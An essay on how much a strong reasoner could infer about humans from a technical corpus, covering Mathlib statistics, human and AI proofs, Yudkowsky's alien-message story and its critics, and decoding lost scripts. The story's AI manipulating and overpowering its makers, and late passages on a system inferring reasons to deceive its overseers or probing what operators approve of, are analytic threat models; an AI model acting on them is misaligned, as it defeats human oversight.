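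A builder can delete those pages, but traces of human thinking in the description of the research itself are harder to remove. In September 2011, physicists in the OPERA collaboration reported that neutrinos sent 730 kilometres from CERN, near Geneva, to a laboratory in Italy had arrived about 60 nanoseconds sooner than light would have. Their paper describes a blind analysis, in which they deliberately used outdated timing corrections until the end so that they couldn't see the true result while they worked. This precaution would be pointless if hopes had no effect on judgement. A model that inferred the reason for it would learn that people tend to find what they expect or want.

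The physicists also declined to interpret the result and said they would keep looking for errors, even though they had calculated that it was six standard errors from zero. One explanation is that people lose standing when a startling claim turns out to be wrong. Their caution is weaker evidence about motives than the blind analysis is, because any reasoner that trusted relativity would also have been cautious. In 2012, the collaboration traced most of the effect to a badly connected fibre-optic cable, and its revised paper reported no significant difference from the speed of light. Someone with both versions could infer that people can do very careful statistics and still miss a simple equipment fault.

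Dated papers also record how a whole field makes mistakes. For example, a table of measurements with their dates and error bars is enough to show that physicists were overconfident. If physicists estimate their uncertainties well and their errors follow a bell curve, about 32% of measurements should be more than one standard error from the true value. Someone could test this by treating the best modern value of a constant as the true one and counting how many older measurements missed it by more than their standard error. In 1986, Henrion and Fischhoff compared old measurements of constants such as the speed of light with later ones and found that physicists had often claimed too much precision.

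Papers also record what their authors choose to emphasize. Gangloff collected 384,000 theorems and other results from 20,144 mathematics papers and tried to predict which ones the authors had stated in their introductions. Measures such as a proof's length and the number of steps leading up to it gave an AUC of 0.63, where 0.5 is guessing. A language model with general pretraining did slightly better, at 0.67. Individual authors also had stable preferences. Estimates from two halves of one author's papers agreed four to six times more than estimates from random sets of papers in the same field. The differences between authors were small, though, and knowing which theorems someone likes is of little use for manipulating them.

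### Examples in mathematics textbooks

In online forum discussions about training models only on mathematics, people have objected that humans wrote the textbooks and filled them with examples and analogies from the world. Probability courses use card games and insurance, mechanics courses use ladders leaning against walls, and game theory courses use prisoners who must decide whether to betray each other. The prisoner example alone would teach a model about crime, punishment and broken trust. One objector conceded that removing the obvious references would probably limit what a model knew about the world, but doubted that the model would then be useful for much.

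A reworded example may also keep a trace of the original. The birthday problem is to find how many people must be in a room before two of them probably share a birthday, and the answer is 23. The archive of Lean's mathematical library contains a formal version that mentions no people, only ways of assigning one of 365 values to each of 23 items. Nothing in mathematics makes 365 special, but a reasoner that also had astronomical data could recognize it as the number of days in Earth's year and wonder why somebody cared about shared dates.

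### How much a choice of theorem can reveal

Lean is a programming language in which people can write proofs for a computer to check, and Mathlib is its main library of mathematics. The theorems in Mathlib would be true whoever had written them, but people chose them from a vast number of alternatives. *Compression is all you need* (Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues, 2026) describes human mathematics as a vanishingly small part of all valid deductions. Most of the rest is material nobody would want, such as proofs that particular long, arbitrary logical formulas can never be true.

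Suppose someone chooses one statement S from N that are equally eligible, and let C be what the chooser is like. The mutual information between them is

I(C;S) = H(S) − H(S|C) ≤ log₂ N

With 1,024 statements, the choice can therefore provide at most 10 bits about the chooser. It provides all 10 only if every statement seemed equally likely beforehand and knowing the chooser would have made the choice fully predictable. If the chooser's taste only narrows the options to 64 statements, and the pick among those is random, H(S|C) is 6 bits and the choice provides 4. If every possible chooser would have narrowed the options to the same 64, the choice provides no information about the chooser.

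Multiplying log₂ N by the number of theorems in Mathlib would therefore greatly overstate the leakage. Gangloff studied three kinds of selection in Mathlib: theorems that contributors listed as a file's main results, theorems on curated lists, and named theorems. Measurable features of a theorem and its proof predicted these selections with AUCs of 0.78 to 0.83. People favored theorems whose proofs were long compared with their statements and drew on a deep chain of results from several fields. One shared set of preferences kept 91% to 99% of the predictive signal for each kind of selection, so a reasoner that has learned those preferences learns little more from another thousand theorems.

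The preferences also partly carried over to other libraries. For a list of 100 famous theorems in Metamath, an older proof system, the preferences found in Mathlib gave an AUC of 0.769, almost as good as the 0.778 from a model fitted to Metamath itself. Gangloff cautions that agreement within one culture may only show what its members have learned to value together. The preference for theorems with short statements and long proofs may also not be specific to humans, since citing such a theorem saves a lot of work for mathematicians of any species.

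### Where people make choices in Mathlib

| Choice | Example | What it may reflect |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | Building the real numbers from Cauchy sequences, when other constructions would also work | Convenience, teaching or history |
| Names | Calling a theorem "Fermat's little theorem" | Who gets credit |
| Lemma size | Splitting a long proof into short, named results | How much people like to handle at once |
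| Generality | Proving a fact for all groups instead of only for the integers | A taste for abstraction, or a wish to avoid repeating work |
| Proof order | Recording one of several valid proofs, with certain lemmas first | How people learned the subject |
| Automation | Leaving a step to a tactic, a command that fills in routine reasoning | What people find tedious |

Names and folders show most clearly how people's organization of mathematics differs from the logical structure of mathematics. Li, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Network Structure of Mathlib*, mapped 308,129 declarations (definitions, theorems and similar items) and the 8.4 million dependency links between them. They compared ways of grouping the declarations on a scale where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means unrelated ones. Grouping by folder agreed well with grouping by name (0.71), but much less with grouping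 by logical dependence (0.34). The folders therefore contain information about how people divide up mathematics that can't be inferred from the logic alone.

Most of the links reflect Lean's design more than mathematicians' thinking, since Lean inserts 74.2% of them automatically. The second most used item, with 69,580 uses, is the fact that everything equals itself, while the Chinese remainder theorem, a famous result about division, isn't in the top 100. Frequent use is therefore a poor sign of what people care about. Gangloff also found that knowing how often later proofs used a theorem didn't improve predictions of whether people singled it out.

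*TheoremGraph* (2026) covers 25 Lean libraries, but 90.5% of its 388,105 declarations come from Mathlib, so it mostly shows one community's choices.

### What Viteri and DeDeo found in proof networks

*Explosive Proofs of Mathematical Truths* (Viteri and DeDeo, 2020) makes the stronger claim that the structure of proofs helps explain how people come to believe them. Belief in long proofs is puzzling because small chances of error accumulate. If each step of a proof has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong and every step has to be right, a proof of 700 steps is more likely than not to contain an error. Yet mathematicians are nearly certain of much longer proofs.

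Viteri and DeDeo analyzed 48 proofs written with the help of Coq, another proof system, including those of the four colour theorem and Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. They expanded each proof into a tree of smaller steps and merged identical pieces, which produced a network of between 40 and 174,597 claims. For comparison, they built four more networks from the references in Euclid's geometry, Apollonius's *Conics*, Spinoza's *Ethics* and Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's last theorem.

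Most claims depended directly on a few others, but a few claims supported hundreds of times more than the average. The share of claims with d direct uses fell roughly as d^(−α), with α averaging 2.15 in the Coq proofs and 1.97 in Euclid. With α near 2, claims with twice as many direct uses are about a quarter as common. Viteri and DeDeo associate this pattern with tinkering and reuse, in which someone builds a new result from a few existing ones and then borrows some of the pieces those were built from. Wiles's proof was an exception, with α at 3.39, partly because he didn't mention common lemmas every time he relied on them.

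They then simulated a reader who believes each claim more strongly when the claims it depends on, or the claims that follow from it, seem true. Because many paths connect the claims, confidence could spread through the network faster than errors accumulated. With a 1% error rate per step, the simulated reader became at least 99% confident of the final theorem in most of the Coq proofs. Relying too much on reasoning backwards from conclusions could reduce the reader's confidence, because doubts about the conclusion then spread to the other claims.

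Viteri and DeDeo measured the network structure of the proofs but simulated the beliefs, so they didn't test whether real mathematicians gain confidence in this way. Their results show that proofs have a structure that would support such reasoning, which is much weaker evidence about human psychology than an experiment on readers would be. The Coq proofs aren't independent of people, since mathematicians wrote them and left the system to fill in the gaps.

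### Human memory or the structure of mathematics

A pattern in proofs reveals nothing about people if anyone doing mathematics would have to produce it. This may be true of the heavy reuse of some claims. Viteri and DeDeo note that networks with the same pattern also occur in biological systems, where no one is doing mathematics.

The size of definitions and lemmas is more likely to reflect human thinking. Aksenov and colleagues counted the tokens in each Mathlib item as written, and the basic symbols left after repeatedly replacing every named concept with its definition. The expanded length roughly doubled with each level of definitions, reaching about 10¹⁰⁴ symbols for the longest item. But the median written length stayed between about 50 and 120 tokens, even for items with hundreds of levels beneath them.

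One explanation is that people can keep only a limited amount in mind, so they name a piece of reasoning before it gets too long. Aksenov and colleagues suggest something like this when they write that definitions mustn't overtax our capacity to remember them. They also give a reason that would apply to any reasoner with limited time, human or not. Under standard assumptions about computational difficulty, many theorems have no short proof whatever definitions someone introduces, so such a reasoner would have to work mostly in the parts of mathematics where naming and reuse save a lot of effort.

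A reasoner with a much larger memory than ours should write longer lemmas if memory sets their size, but lemmas of about the same size as ours if reusable ideas in mathematics simply come in small pieces. Human proofs can't show which explanation is right because human memory doesn't vary enough.

### Comparing human and machine proofs

By late 2026, AI systems had written enough formal mathematics to compare with human libraries. *Lean Census* (Asher and Pellegrino, 2026) examined three libraries, including Mathlib, in which people review every contribution, and four that AI systems wrote with little or no line-by-line review. The AI libraries contain about 10.9 million lines, compared with 2.6 million in the human ones. The count excludes some very large projects, such as a proof of Fermat's last theorem that, according to Gangloff, Claude formalized largely on its own in eleven days.

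| Measure | Human libraries | AI libraries |
|---|---|---|
| Median proof length, in tokens | 10 to 17 | 22 to 49 |
| Intermediate claims inside each theorem's proof | 0.21 to 0.64 | 0.81 to 3.22 |
| Declarations that other files can't use | 1 to 4% | 14 to 37% |

These results fit the memory explanation, since the AI systems put more into each proof and people split more of their reasoning into separate lemmas. But Asher and Pellegrino also checked Mathlib's archive of one-off proofs, which people wrote without intending others to build on them. Those proofs average 0.89 intermediate claims, within the AI range. The purpose of a proof may explain much of the difference in structure. It doesn't explain why AI systems keep so many results private, because people rarely do that even in the archive. This difference may reflect cooperation more than memory, since people writing a shared library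 expect strangers to use their results.

Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, compared Mathlib with 96 projects from OpenAI's collection of AI-written mathematics. Aryal calculated how much shorter each proof could be if its author proved every repeated piece once and reused it. Mathlib's proofs achieved 73% of that saving, and OpenAI's achieved 31%. Part of the gap came from automated tactics, but among proofs that used none, the figures were still 86% and 55%. A valid proof evidently doesn't need as much reuse as people put into theirs. But Mathlib's contributors have spent years tidying each other's work, so the gap doesn't show that people reuse more because their memory is limited.

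The most controlled comparison of human and AI proofs uses the same theorems in the same order. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had three AI models prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements*, citing only definitions, basic assumptions and earlier propositions. They compared the citations with those in Thomas Heath's English translation. The number of times proofs reused each result followed the same heavy-tailed pattern in the human and AI versions, which is some evidence that the pattern doesn't depend on human memory.

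The models cited different things, though. About 40% of Claude Opus 4.6's citations were to definitions and basic assumptions, compared with 13% of Heath's. For one proposition about ratios, Heath cites three earlier theorems, while the AI version works directly from the definition of proportion. Li, Zhou and colleagues suggest that people cite established results partly to save mental effort. Telling GPT-6 Astra to prefer established results made almost no difference.

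Part of this contrast probably comes from how much each author writes down. About 68% of Opus's proofs followed the same argument as Heath's and differed only in how finely they cited its steps, for instance by naming an assumption that Heath leaves unstated. The researchers had also told the models to list everything they used. Still, when the researchers counted only citations to other propositions, the models tended to cite propositions from further back than Heath did.

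Differences between human and machine proofs are more informative than similarities. If a machine writes a valid proof without some human habit, mathematics doesn't require that habit. A shared pattern could come from mathematics, but the models could also have learned it from people, because all three had general pretraining, which probably included Euclid. The models also worked on Euclid's choice of propositions, in his order.

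To tell whether lemmas are short because of human memory limits or because of the mathematics itself, a researcher would need provers trained without human proofs. The researcher could train several from the same axioms, give each a different amount of working memory, and let them choose which lemmas to name. All of them would need the same reward, because a prover rewarded for brevity would reuse lemmas however much memory it had. If the lemmas grew longer as memory increased, the short ones in Mathlib would be fairly good evidence that the people who wrote them can't keep much in mind at once.

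## How much a very strong reasoner could infer from little evidence

The inferences so far have needed only some physics, statistics and patience. A much more capable reasoner might infer more from the same data, and a builder can't rule that out by checking what people or current models find. The best-known argument that such a reasoner would need very little evidence comes from a short story about aliens. Critics have mostly attacked one passage in it, about a falling apple.

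### Four million bits from the stars

Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008) is set in a world where the average IQ is 140 on our scale. One day the stars start to change brightness, one every 1.005 seconds as seen from Earth. Each becomes exactly 256 times brighter or dimmer, so observers can record the changes as a string of bits.

The scientists first notice repetition. The second group of 32 bits differs from the first in only 7 places, while two random groups would differ in about 16. Each group seems to consist of four smaller groups of 8 bits. After 16,384 bits the message almost repeats, which suggests a grid with 512 of the 32-bit groups in each row, like a picture with four colour channels. But the groups change less along a row than down a column, which the scientists wouldn't expect of an ordinary flat picture. The message stops after 32 × 512 × 256 = 4,194,304 bits, or about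 seven weeks.

Years later, two theories remain. One is that the grid shows objects in five-dimensional space, and the other is that it describes a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that updates by fixed rules. To guard against theories that merely fit the data they were built on, the scientists show bright students only the first 32 rows and test how well the students' models predict the other 224.

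A second grid arrives after ten years. From its first 128 bits, the scientists can tell that the objects in the five-dimensional space have moved slightly and that none of the leading automata would have produced this grid. The third grid contains information about acceleration, and they have to revise their physics substantially. The fifth looks almost exactly as they expect.

Thousands of years later, the grids show tentacled creatures trying to teach humans the word "rock". The humans work out the aliens' psychology, talk them into providing internet access and take over their world. The humans represent a fast AI, and the aliens represent us.

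The story gives much better support for the physics than for the psychology. Each theory of the physics has to predict a new grid, and that grid could refute it. The scientists conclude that the aliens reproduce asexually because this seems the most likely way for such stupid creatures to have built a technological civilization, but nothing they observe tests this. Frost kept the inference in *That Alien Message – The Animation* (2024), and a commenter objected that nobody could learn how a creature reproduces from footage of it touching a rock. Creatures with too many different biologies would produce the same footage.

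### How much one bit can rule out

Yudkowsky accepts that finite data can reveal only so much. The limit he gives is that one more bit can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. To see why, suppose every hypothesis makes a definite prediction about the next bit, and the hypotheses that predict a 1 have a total probability of p. A 1 eliminates the others, with probability 1 − p, and a 0 eliminates p. The expected amount eliminated is therefore

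p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p) ≤ ½

and it reaches one half only when p = ½. Frost simplifies this to say that each bit can at most halve your uncertainty, but a surprising bit can do much more. If the hypotheses that predict a 1 have a total probability of one in a thousand, a 1 eliminates 99.9% of the probability. It just rarely arrives.

A limit of one halving per bit is very generous, since 4,194,304 halvings would be enough to pick out one possibility from 2^4,194,304 equally likely ones. Yudkowsky mentions two other limits that matter more for a corpus. A redundant message can't convey more than its compressed version, and a reasoner learns nothing about a quantity from a bit that doesn't correlate with it across the worlds the reasoner considers possible.

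### The ideal reasoner, and why nobody can build it

Yudkowsky compares his fictional scientists with Solomonoff induction, a mathematical ideal of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. The ideal reasoner considers every prediction rule that a computer program could follow. It gives each rule an initial weight, with simpler rules getting more, and combines their predictions:

ξ(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ μᵢ(x)

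Here x is the data so far, μᵢ(x) is the probability of that data under rule i, and wᵢ is the rule's initial weight. A rule whose program is K bits long might get a weight of about 2^(−K). Rules that predict badly lose influence because their μᵢ(x) shrinks.

Suppose only two rules exist. "Always zero" takes 10 bits to write, and "ten zeros, then ones" takes 20. After ten zeros, both rules fit, but the reasoner still favors the first by 1,024 to 1 because it is 10 bits shorter. A 1 as the next bit would eliminate the first rule and make the reasoner certain of the second.

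*Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) explains in what sense this reasoner is as good as any other. A predictor that gave probability p to what actually happened loses −log₂ p bits, so a fifty-fifty guess loses one bit. Because ξ(x) includes the term wᵢμᵢ(x), it can't be smaller than that term. Taking logarithms shows that the mixture's total loss exceeds that of rule i by at most −log₂ wᵢ. If the best rule has a 1,000-bit program, the mixture never falls more than about 1,000 bits behind it, however long the data continue. The LessWrong wiki entry *Solomonoff induction* similarly notes that the mixture contains an exact copy of you, so it can do only a limited amount worse than you would.

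This makes Solomonoff induction an upper limit for long runs of data, but a looser one for short runs. A program that already contained human history and several languages might be billions of bits long, and the guarantee allows the mixture to fall billions of bits behind it. A model with general pretraining could therefore infer more from a small technical file than the ideal reasoner, which starts with no knowledge of people. The weights also depend on the choice of programming language, which could matter a lot after three pictures but matters little after enough data.

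No computer can run the full mixture. Sterkenburg gives a short version of an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Suppose a computable predictor could eventually learn every computable sequence. A program could then run the predictor and, at each step, output a bit to which the predictor assigns a probability of at most one half. The resulting sequence is computable because a program produced it. But the predictor never assigns the correct bit a probability above one half, so it never learns the sequence, which contradicts the assumption.

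Every real system therefore has blind spots, but they offer a corpus builder little reassurance, because Putnam's sequence is designed to defeat one particular predictor and programmers don't write booking software that way. The amount of computation required is a more useful limit. There are 2^1,000 strings of 1,000 bits, so searching every program of even that modest length is infeasible, and a real reasoner has to guess where to look.

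### Three frames of a falling apple

The claim that drew the most criticism is Yudkowsky's statement that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have invented general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. The theory might not be its dominant hypothesis, but the superintelligence would be directly considering it. He adds that it might even guess the theory from the first frame if it also saw a bent blade of grass.

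titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name, replied in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023). titotal agrees that the first few frames would reveal a lot. If the apple turned slightly between two frames, points near its middle would move further across the image than points near its edge, and some marks would vanish on one side while new ones appeared on the other. A reasoner could infer a solid object in three dimensions. A third frame would show that the apple was speeding up.

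Gravity is much harder, because nothing in the picture shows that masses attract each other. titotal considers two apples of 0.1 kilograms, half a metre apart. The force between them is

F = Gm₁m₂/r² = (6.7 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1 × 0.1)/0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons

In ten seconds, this would move each apple by a little over a billionth of a metre, or about a millionth of a pixel if one pixel covers a millimetre. (titotal gives a distance about ten times smaller, apparently because the calculation doesn't divide the force by the apple's mass.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple with a force several billion times greater. Averaging over many videos might not help, since two apples side by side could change the airflow in a way that pulls them together.

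The apples would look like evidence against Newton's theory, because they fall side by side and don't approach each other. titotal suggests simpler explanations, such as that the ground could exert a constant force on everything or the camera could be in an accelerating spaceship. Newton's explanation requires an unseen object about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in view. Telling Newton's theory from Einstein's is even harder, and historically took precise observations of Mercury's orbit and of starlight passing the sun.

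Once a reasoner is confident that the apple accelerates at a constant rate, a 2,001st frame of video adds almost nothing to the first 2,000. titotal then reveals that the apple and the grass in the article's pictures are computer graphics, made with software that included neither theory of gravity. A reasoner that deduced general relativity from those pictures would have been wrong about how they were made.

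### Considering a hypothesis and believing it

Yudkowsky and titotal are partly answering different questions. Yudkowsky says that the superintelligence would consider general relativity. titotal takes the passage to mean that the superintelligence would give the theory a fairly high probability, but admits that other readings are possible. A reasoner can list a theory using mathematics alone, but it needs evidence to prefer that theory to its rivals. If two theories predict the three frames equally well, the frames don't change the prior odds between them.

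Several people who commented on titotal's article therefore argued about the prior. One suggested that general relativity might be as simple as Newton's theory for a mind that found curved geometry natural, since Einstein's main equation is short. Solving it on a computer is complicated, but that is a different measure of simplicity. titotal replied that electromagnetism and the constant speed of light gave Einstein reasons to want such a theory, and that three frames wouldn't provide those reasons. The commenter thought the three-frame claim itself might be an overstatement and was not defending it.

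Others pointed out that a real photograph contains much more than the fall. Shadows show where the light comes from, water droplets bend it, and a cheap lens bends different colours by different amounts. Three uncompressed frames from a basic webcam hold about 22 million bits, while the known laws of physics might fit into a few thousand. But a reasoner also has to explain how the laws lead to those particular pixels, which involves a camera, a planet and an apple tree. Another commenter noted that this could take far more bits than the laws. An ideal reasoner might then prefer slightly more complicated laws if they made the rest of the explanation shorter.

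One reply to the point about computer graphics, especially relevant to a technical corpus, is that somebody made the picture and chose to show it to the reasoner. Even if the apple is fake, the picture is therefore evidence that there are creatures who make pictures of apples. It is fairly good evidence about those creatures, though poor evidence about gravity.

titotal has the better argument about what the reasoner should believe, and none of the replies shows how the frames could favor general relativity. But a hypothesis can matter even if the reasoner has only listed it as a possibility. Suppose a system considers 1,000 theories of what its operators will approve of and has no idea which is right. If it can act and watch their reactions, ten well-chosen yes-or-no answers could be enough to identify the right one, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. A deployed system can usually get such answers, but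 the webcam setup in the example allows only observation, as does training on a fixed corpus.

### Decoding an unexplained file

In 2022, a member of the online forum LessWrong set a contest to test whether ordinary people could do something like what the scientists in the story do. Contestants had two weeks to work out what process had generated an unexplained file, supposedly from a friend at NASA, and they did so in two days.

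The file held 2,095 numbers, each stored in 8 bytes. The program that generated it started with a queue containing 1.3, 2.1 and −0.5, and repeatedly looked at the next two numbers, x and y. If either was above 2 or below −2, the program removed x and put half of it at the end of the queue. Otherwise it removed both and added xy + 1, x − y and y − x. The file listed all the numbers in order. The winner wrote a short program that reproduced every byte.

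The file's format helped contestants a lot. The numbers were in double-precision floating point, which most computers use for numbers with a fractional part and which divides 64 bits into a sign, an exponent and a fraction. Once someone tried that format, the bytes became numbers such as 1.3, 2.1, −0.5 and 0.65, and a patient reader could start to look for arithmetic relations between them. The winner said that knowing the format had saved a lot of time. The organizer later regretted the choice and thought the puzzle had been a little too easy, but still counted the result as a point in favor of intelligence.

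One contestant compared the 64-bit blocks only by how many bits they had in common and found that similar blocks lay along straight lines when plotted by position. This showed that later blocks depended on much earlier ones. Someone who had never seen floating-point numbers could have got that far and might eventually have worked out the format, but the contest doesn't show how long that would take.

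The supposedly alien file also contained evidence, unrelated to the puzzle, that its makers had ten fingers. The number 1.3 has no exact binary form, so its bytes contain a repeating pattern. A contestant noticed that the early numbers were fractions whose denominators had only 2 and 5 as prime factors, which happens when someone types the starting values in base ten.

A similar thing happened with another puzzle on the forum, a file meant to look like readings from an alien sensor. Its maker invented a transmission format with a check bit in every group of seven. A reader worked out the groups, the 24-bit pixels and the layout of the colour filters, and recovered a photograph of a crystal. The reader also saw the blocky marks of JPEG compression, which the maker hadn't checked for. JPEG is designed around human eyesight, so the marks were evidence of the human origin that the maker had tried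 to disguise.

The organizer of the first contest followed it with *Challenge*, a much harder puzzle. Its program was about as short as the first one and used only whole-number arithmetic, logic and lists, but took nearly ten minutes to run. The organizer said it would be a shock if anyone solved it, and the discussion contains no solution. One participant suspected that many readers had used up their interest on the first puzzle, so the lack of a solution is only weak evidence that people can't solve it. But the organizer gave a persuasive explanation for the difference in difficulty. Each number in the first file was a simple function of one or two earlier numbers, so contestants could find the program one piece at a time. Other short programs can mix their data so thoroughly that no piece makes sense on its own.

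Real code corpora are much closer to the first puzzle because they contain programs that read and write floating-point numbers, and documentation of the format. A model trained on them would have the same help as the contestants. Files without that help are more like an undeciphered script or a message sent to another star.

### One species out of 2¹⁰⁰

Suppose a reasoner starts with 2¹⁰⁰ possible toolmaking species, about 1.3 million trillion trillion, each equally likely to have made a corpus. It needs almost exactly 100 bits of evidence to raise the right one to even odds, and ten more to raise it to about 1,000 to 1. A 12-letter word in an ordinary text file takes up about 100 bits.

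The GitHub part of Seed-Coder's code corpus contains a trillion tokens. At four bytes per token, that is 32 trillion bits, so a reasoner that needs 100 bits needs only one part in 320 billion. A builder can't make the corpus safe by shrinking it, because a corpus of fewer than 100 bits would be useless for training.

One real limit is how well the data correlate with facts about the species. Suppose the species differ in 100 yes-or-no features, and each trace points to the right answer about one feature nine times in ten. Each trace then provides about 0.53 bits, as with the makers' sleeping habits earlier, so the reasoner needs at least 189 of them. If each trace is right only 51% of the time, it provides about 0.0003 bits, and the reasoner needs about 350,000, which is still tiny compared with a trillion tokens. If the traces are right exactly half the time, they provide no information,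 however many there are.

Redundancy is another limit, because the calculation assumes that errors in different traces are independent. A billion files in base ten provide only one piece of evidence on the question about fingers and none on the other 99 questions.

The last limit is the time needed to search through the possibilities. A computer that checked a billion billion species every second would need about 40,000 years to check the whole list. But if separate traces reveal separate features, the reasoner can settle each question on its own, which requires comparing only 200 answers. In the reconstruction of a body from eight engineering standards, for example, the doorways gave a limit on height and the colour curves gave the number of colour channels. Encryption prevents this approach by making the evidence useless until the reader has the whole key. Evidence about bodies, such as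 a staircase, isn't encrypted, so search is probably a weaker barrier to inferring facts about bodies than to solving a deliberately difficult puzzle.

In this example, the reasoner could identify a species but would know only 100 yes-or-no facts, far too few for a working model of human psychology. The human genome alone holds about six billion bits (three billion letters at two bits each), and much of what people know and want also depends on upbringing and culture. The reasoner would need to find a lot of this information in the corpus, work it out from theory, or do without it.

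### Facts that follow from theory and facts that don't

Some facts about people would be likely for any creatures that evolved and built machines. Physics implies that they need energy and that their bodies wear out. Any reasoner with a finite brain or processor has limited attention and makes mistakes. Natural selection also has some fairly general consequences. In the simplest model, a gene for helping relatives spreads when

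rB > C

where B is the benefit to the relative, C is the cost to the helper, and r measures how closely they are related. For full brothers and sisters r is one half, so helping pays when the benefit is more than twice the cost. A reasoner that knew the makers had evolved could guess that they favor their relatives without having seen a single family. It couldn't guess how their families are organized.

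Other facts are historical accidents. Physics doesn't require a seven-day week, and some of the earliest four-limbed animals had seven or eight digits on each limb, so ten fingers were not inevitable. In the discussion of *Challenge*, a commenter warned designers of alien puzzles against copying "historical accidents" from human file formats, most of which are barely good enough to fool human senses.

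| Fact about the makers | What theory alone suggests | Trace that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| They make mistakes | Nearly certain | Boxes that ask for confirmation |
| They see by the light of their star | Likely for creatures living on the surface | The table of the eye's sensitivity |
| They care for their young | Fairly likely if the young need years of learning | Rules that require a parent to be present |
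| They have two sexes | Possible, but other arrangements would work | The list of organs in radiation doses |
| They have ten fingers | One possibility among many | Base ten, together with input devices |
| They rest every seventh day | Almost nothing | Nitrogen dioxide over cities |
| Their programmers use English words | Nothing | The keywords of programming languages |

Many facts are somewhere in between, and a reasoner with no biology in its corpus would be much less sure of the third and fourth rows. Astronomy has a similar division. One commenter on titotal's article noted that people can detect a planet around another star and estimate what its atmosphere is like, but can't work out where its islands are or what any inhabitants would find beautiful. The positions of islands depend on too many small events for any reasoner, however intelligent, to work them out without seeing them.

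Deleting data can hide some facts from a strong reasoner, but not those it would expect anyway. Deleting every calendar, timetable and city air record could hide the seven-day week, because nothing else implies it. A strong reasoner would still expect people to make mistakes, even if every error message were deleted.

This is partly reassuring for a builder worried about manipulation, because persuading a particular person depends heavily on accidental facts, such as the language they speak and what their friends would think. But a system might need only general facts to see a reason for deception. If it realized that somebody with limited attention judges its output and could change or stop it, it could infer that looking good is different from being good. Kumar and Garrabrant's transit planner fails in this way, and removing human traces from the corpus can't guarantee that a strong reasoner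 won't make the same inference.

### From three frames to a corpus

Yudkowsky's argument shows that data isn't safe just because there is little of it, and that it may contain information clever people have failed to find, but not that any real system would find it. His scientists have ten years between grids, mathematics and physics of their own, and several generations of geniuses, whereas a training run has a fixed amount of computation. Training rewards a model for inferring the makers' psychology only if that improves its predictions enough to justify the computation.

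titotal's argument establishes that intelligence can't replace missing observations. titotal uses the example of Henry Cavendish, who measured the attraction between lead balls in the 1790s with an apparatus built for the purpose and enclosed against draughts. Nobody could collect such data by accident. The same applies to people, since a corpus without any trace of the seven-day week wouldn't reveal it to any reasoner. titotal doubts, though, that the limits of an AI with two pictures will reassure anyone, because no real system would have so little to go on.

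Unlike a webcam pointed at an apple, a technical corpus would normally include Cavendish's result, the astronomical tables and the equations of general relativity, so a reasoner would not have to infer how gravity works. It may also include experiments that isolated one human variable at a time, such as those behind the equal-loudness contours and the colour-matching curves. These experiments are as well designed for studying human senses as Cavendish's apparatus was for studying gravity.

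The point about later frames also applies only partly. More files of the same kind soon stop adding information, but a corpus combines programs, standards, measurements and proofs, and a new kind of file can let a reasoner answer a question that the others leave open. A builder who removes the best evidence about a fact should therefore look for other kinds of data that depend on it. For instance, deleting calendars and payroll programs won't hide the seven-day week if the corpus still has two or three years of air measurements from London.

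## What lost scripts and interstellar messages show about decoding without a key

Attempts to decode lost scripts and interstellar messages provide evidence of how well people can understand records that nobody has explained to them. Scholars have learned to read some lost scripts but have failed with others for more than a century. Scientists and artists have also composed messages for readers who share no language with them, and have tested a few on the public.

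### How Ventris read Linear B

In 1900, the archaeologist Arthur Evans began digging at Knossos in Crete and found clay tablets in two unknown scripts, Linear A and Linear B. No bilingual text turned up for either. Linear B has roughly 90 signs that spell out words, too many for an alphabet and too few for a script with a sign for every word, so each probably stood for a syllable. Many tablets had small pictures of goods beside numbers, which showed they were accounts.

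Alice Kober, a classicist at Brooklyn College, deliberately studied Linear B without first guessing its language. She recorded how often each sign occurred, where in a word it stood and which signs were next to it, filling about 180,000 index cards. Between 1945 and 1948 she showed that the words changed their endings, as Latin words do, and used these changes to find signs that shared a sound.

Latin can illustrate the method. Suppose a scribe writes the words for "master" and "wolf" with one sign per syllable and leaves off the final s. *Dominus* and *domini* become do-mi-nu and do-mi-ni, while *lupus* and *lupi* become lu-pu and lu-pi. A reader who can't pronounce any of the signs can still see that only the last sign of each word changes. The signs for nu and ni probably share a consonant, which belongs to the stem. The signs for nu and pu probably share a vowel, which belongs to the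 ending. Kober published a table of such relations for ten signs.

Michael Ventris, an English architect, extended the idea to a larger grid, with a row for each unknown consonant and a column for each unknown vowel. In such a grid, correctly guessing the sound of one sign gives the consonant for its whole row and the vowel for its whole column.

The guesses came from place names. Some groups of signs appeared on the tablets from Crete but not on those from Pylos, on the Greek mainland, and Ventris suspected that they named Cretan towns. One group began with a sign so common at the start of words that he took it for the vowel a. He borrowed two more values from similar signs in a later script from Cyprus, and the grid then gave the third sign as ni. The word fitted Amnisos, the port of Knossos. Its last sign, so, also ended a shorter word that he could now read as ko-no-so, or Knossos.

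As Ventris filled in the grid, the other words began to look like an early form of Greek. He hadn't expected this, since he had long thought the language was related to Etruscan. He announced the result on BBC radio in July 1952. The best test came from a tablet he hadn't used, which archaeologists had dug up at Pylos that summer. The word next to its pictures of three-legged cauldrons was ti-ri-po-de, "tripods", when read with his sound values.

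Kober's part needed almost no knowledge of the people who wrote the tablets, so a patient reasoner that had never met people could probably repeat it. The rest depended on Greek and on town names that later Greek writers had mentioned. Without those, the reasoner might complete the grid and never learn how any sign sounded, though it would still learn from the pictures that somebody counted chariots.

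### One quick success and two failures

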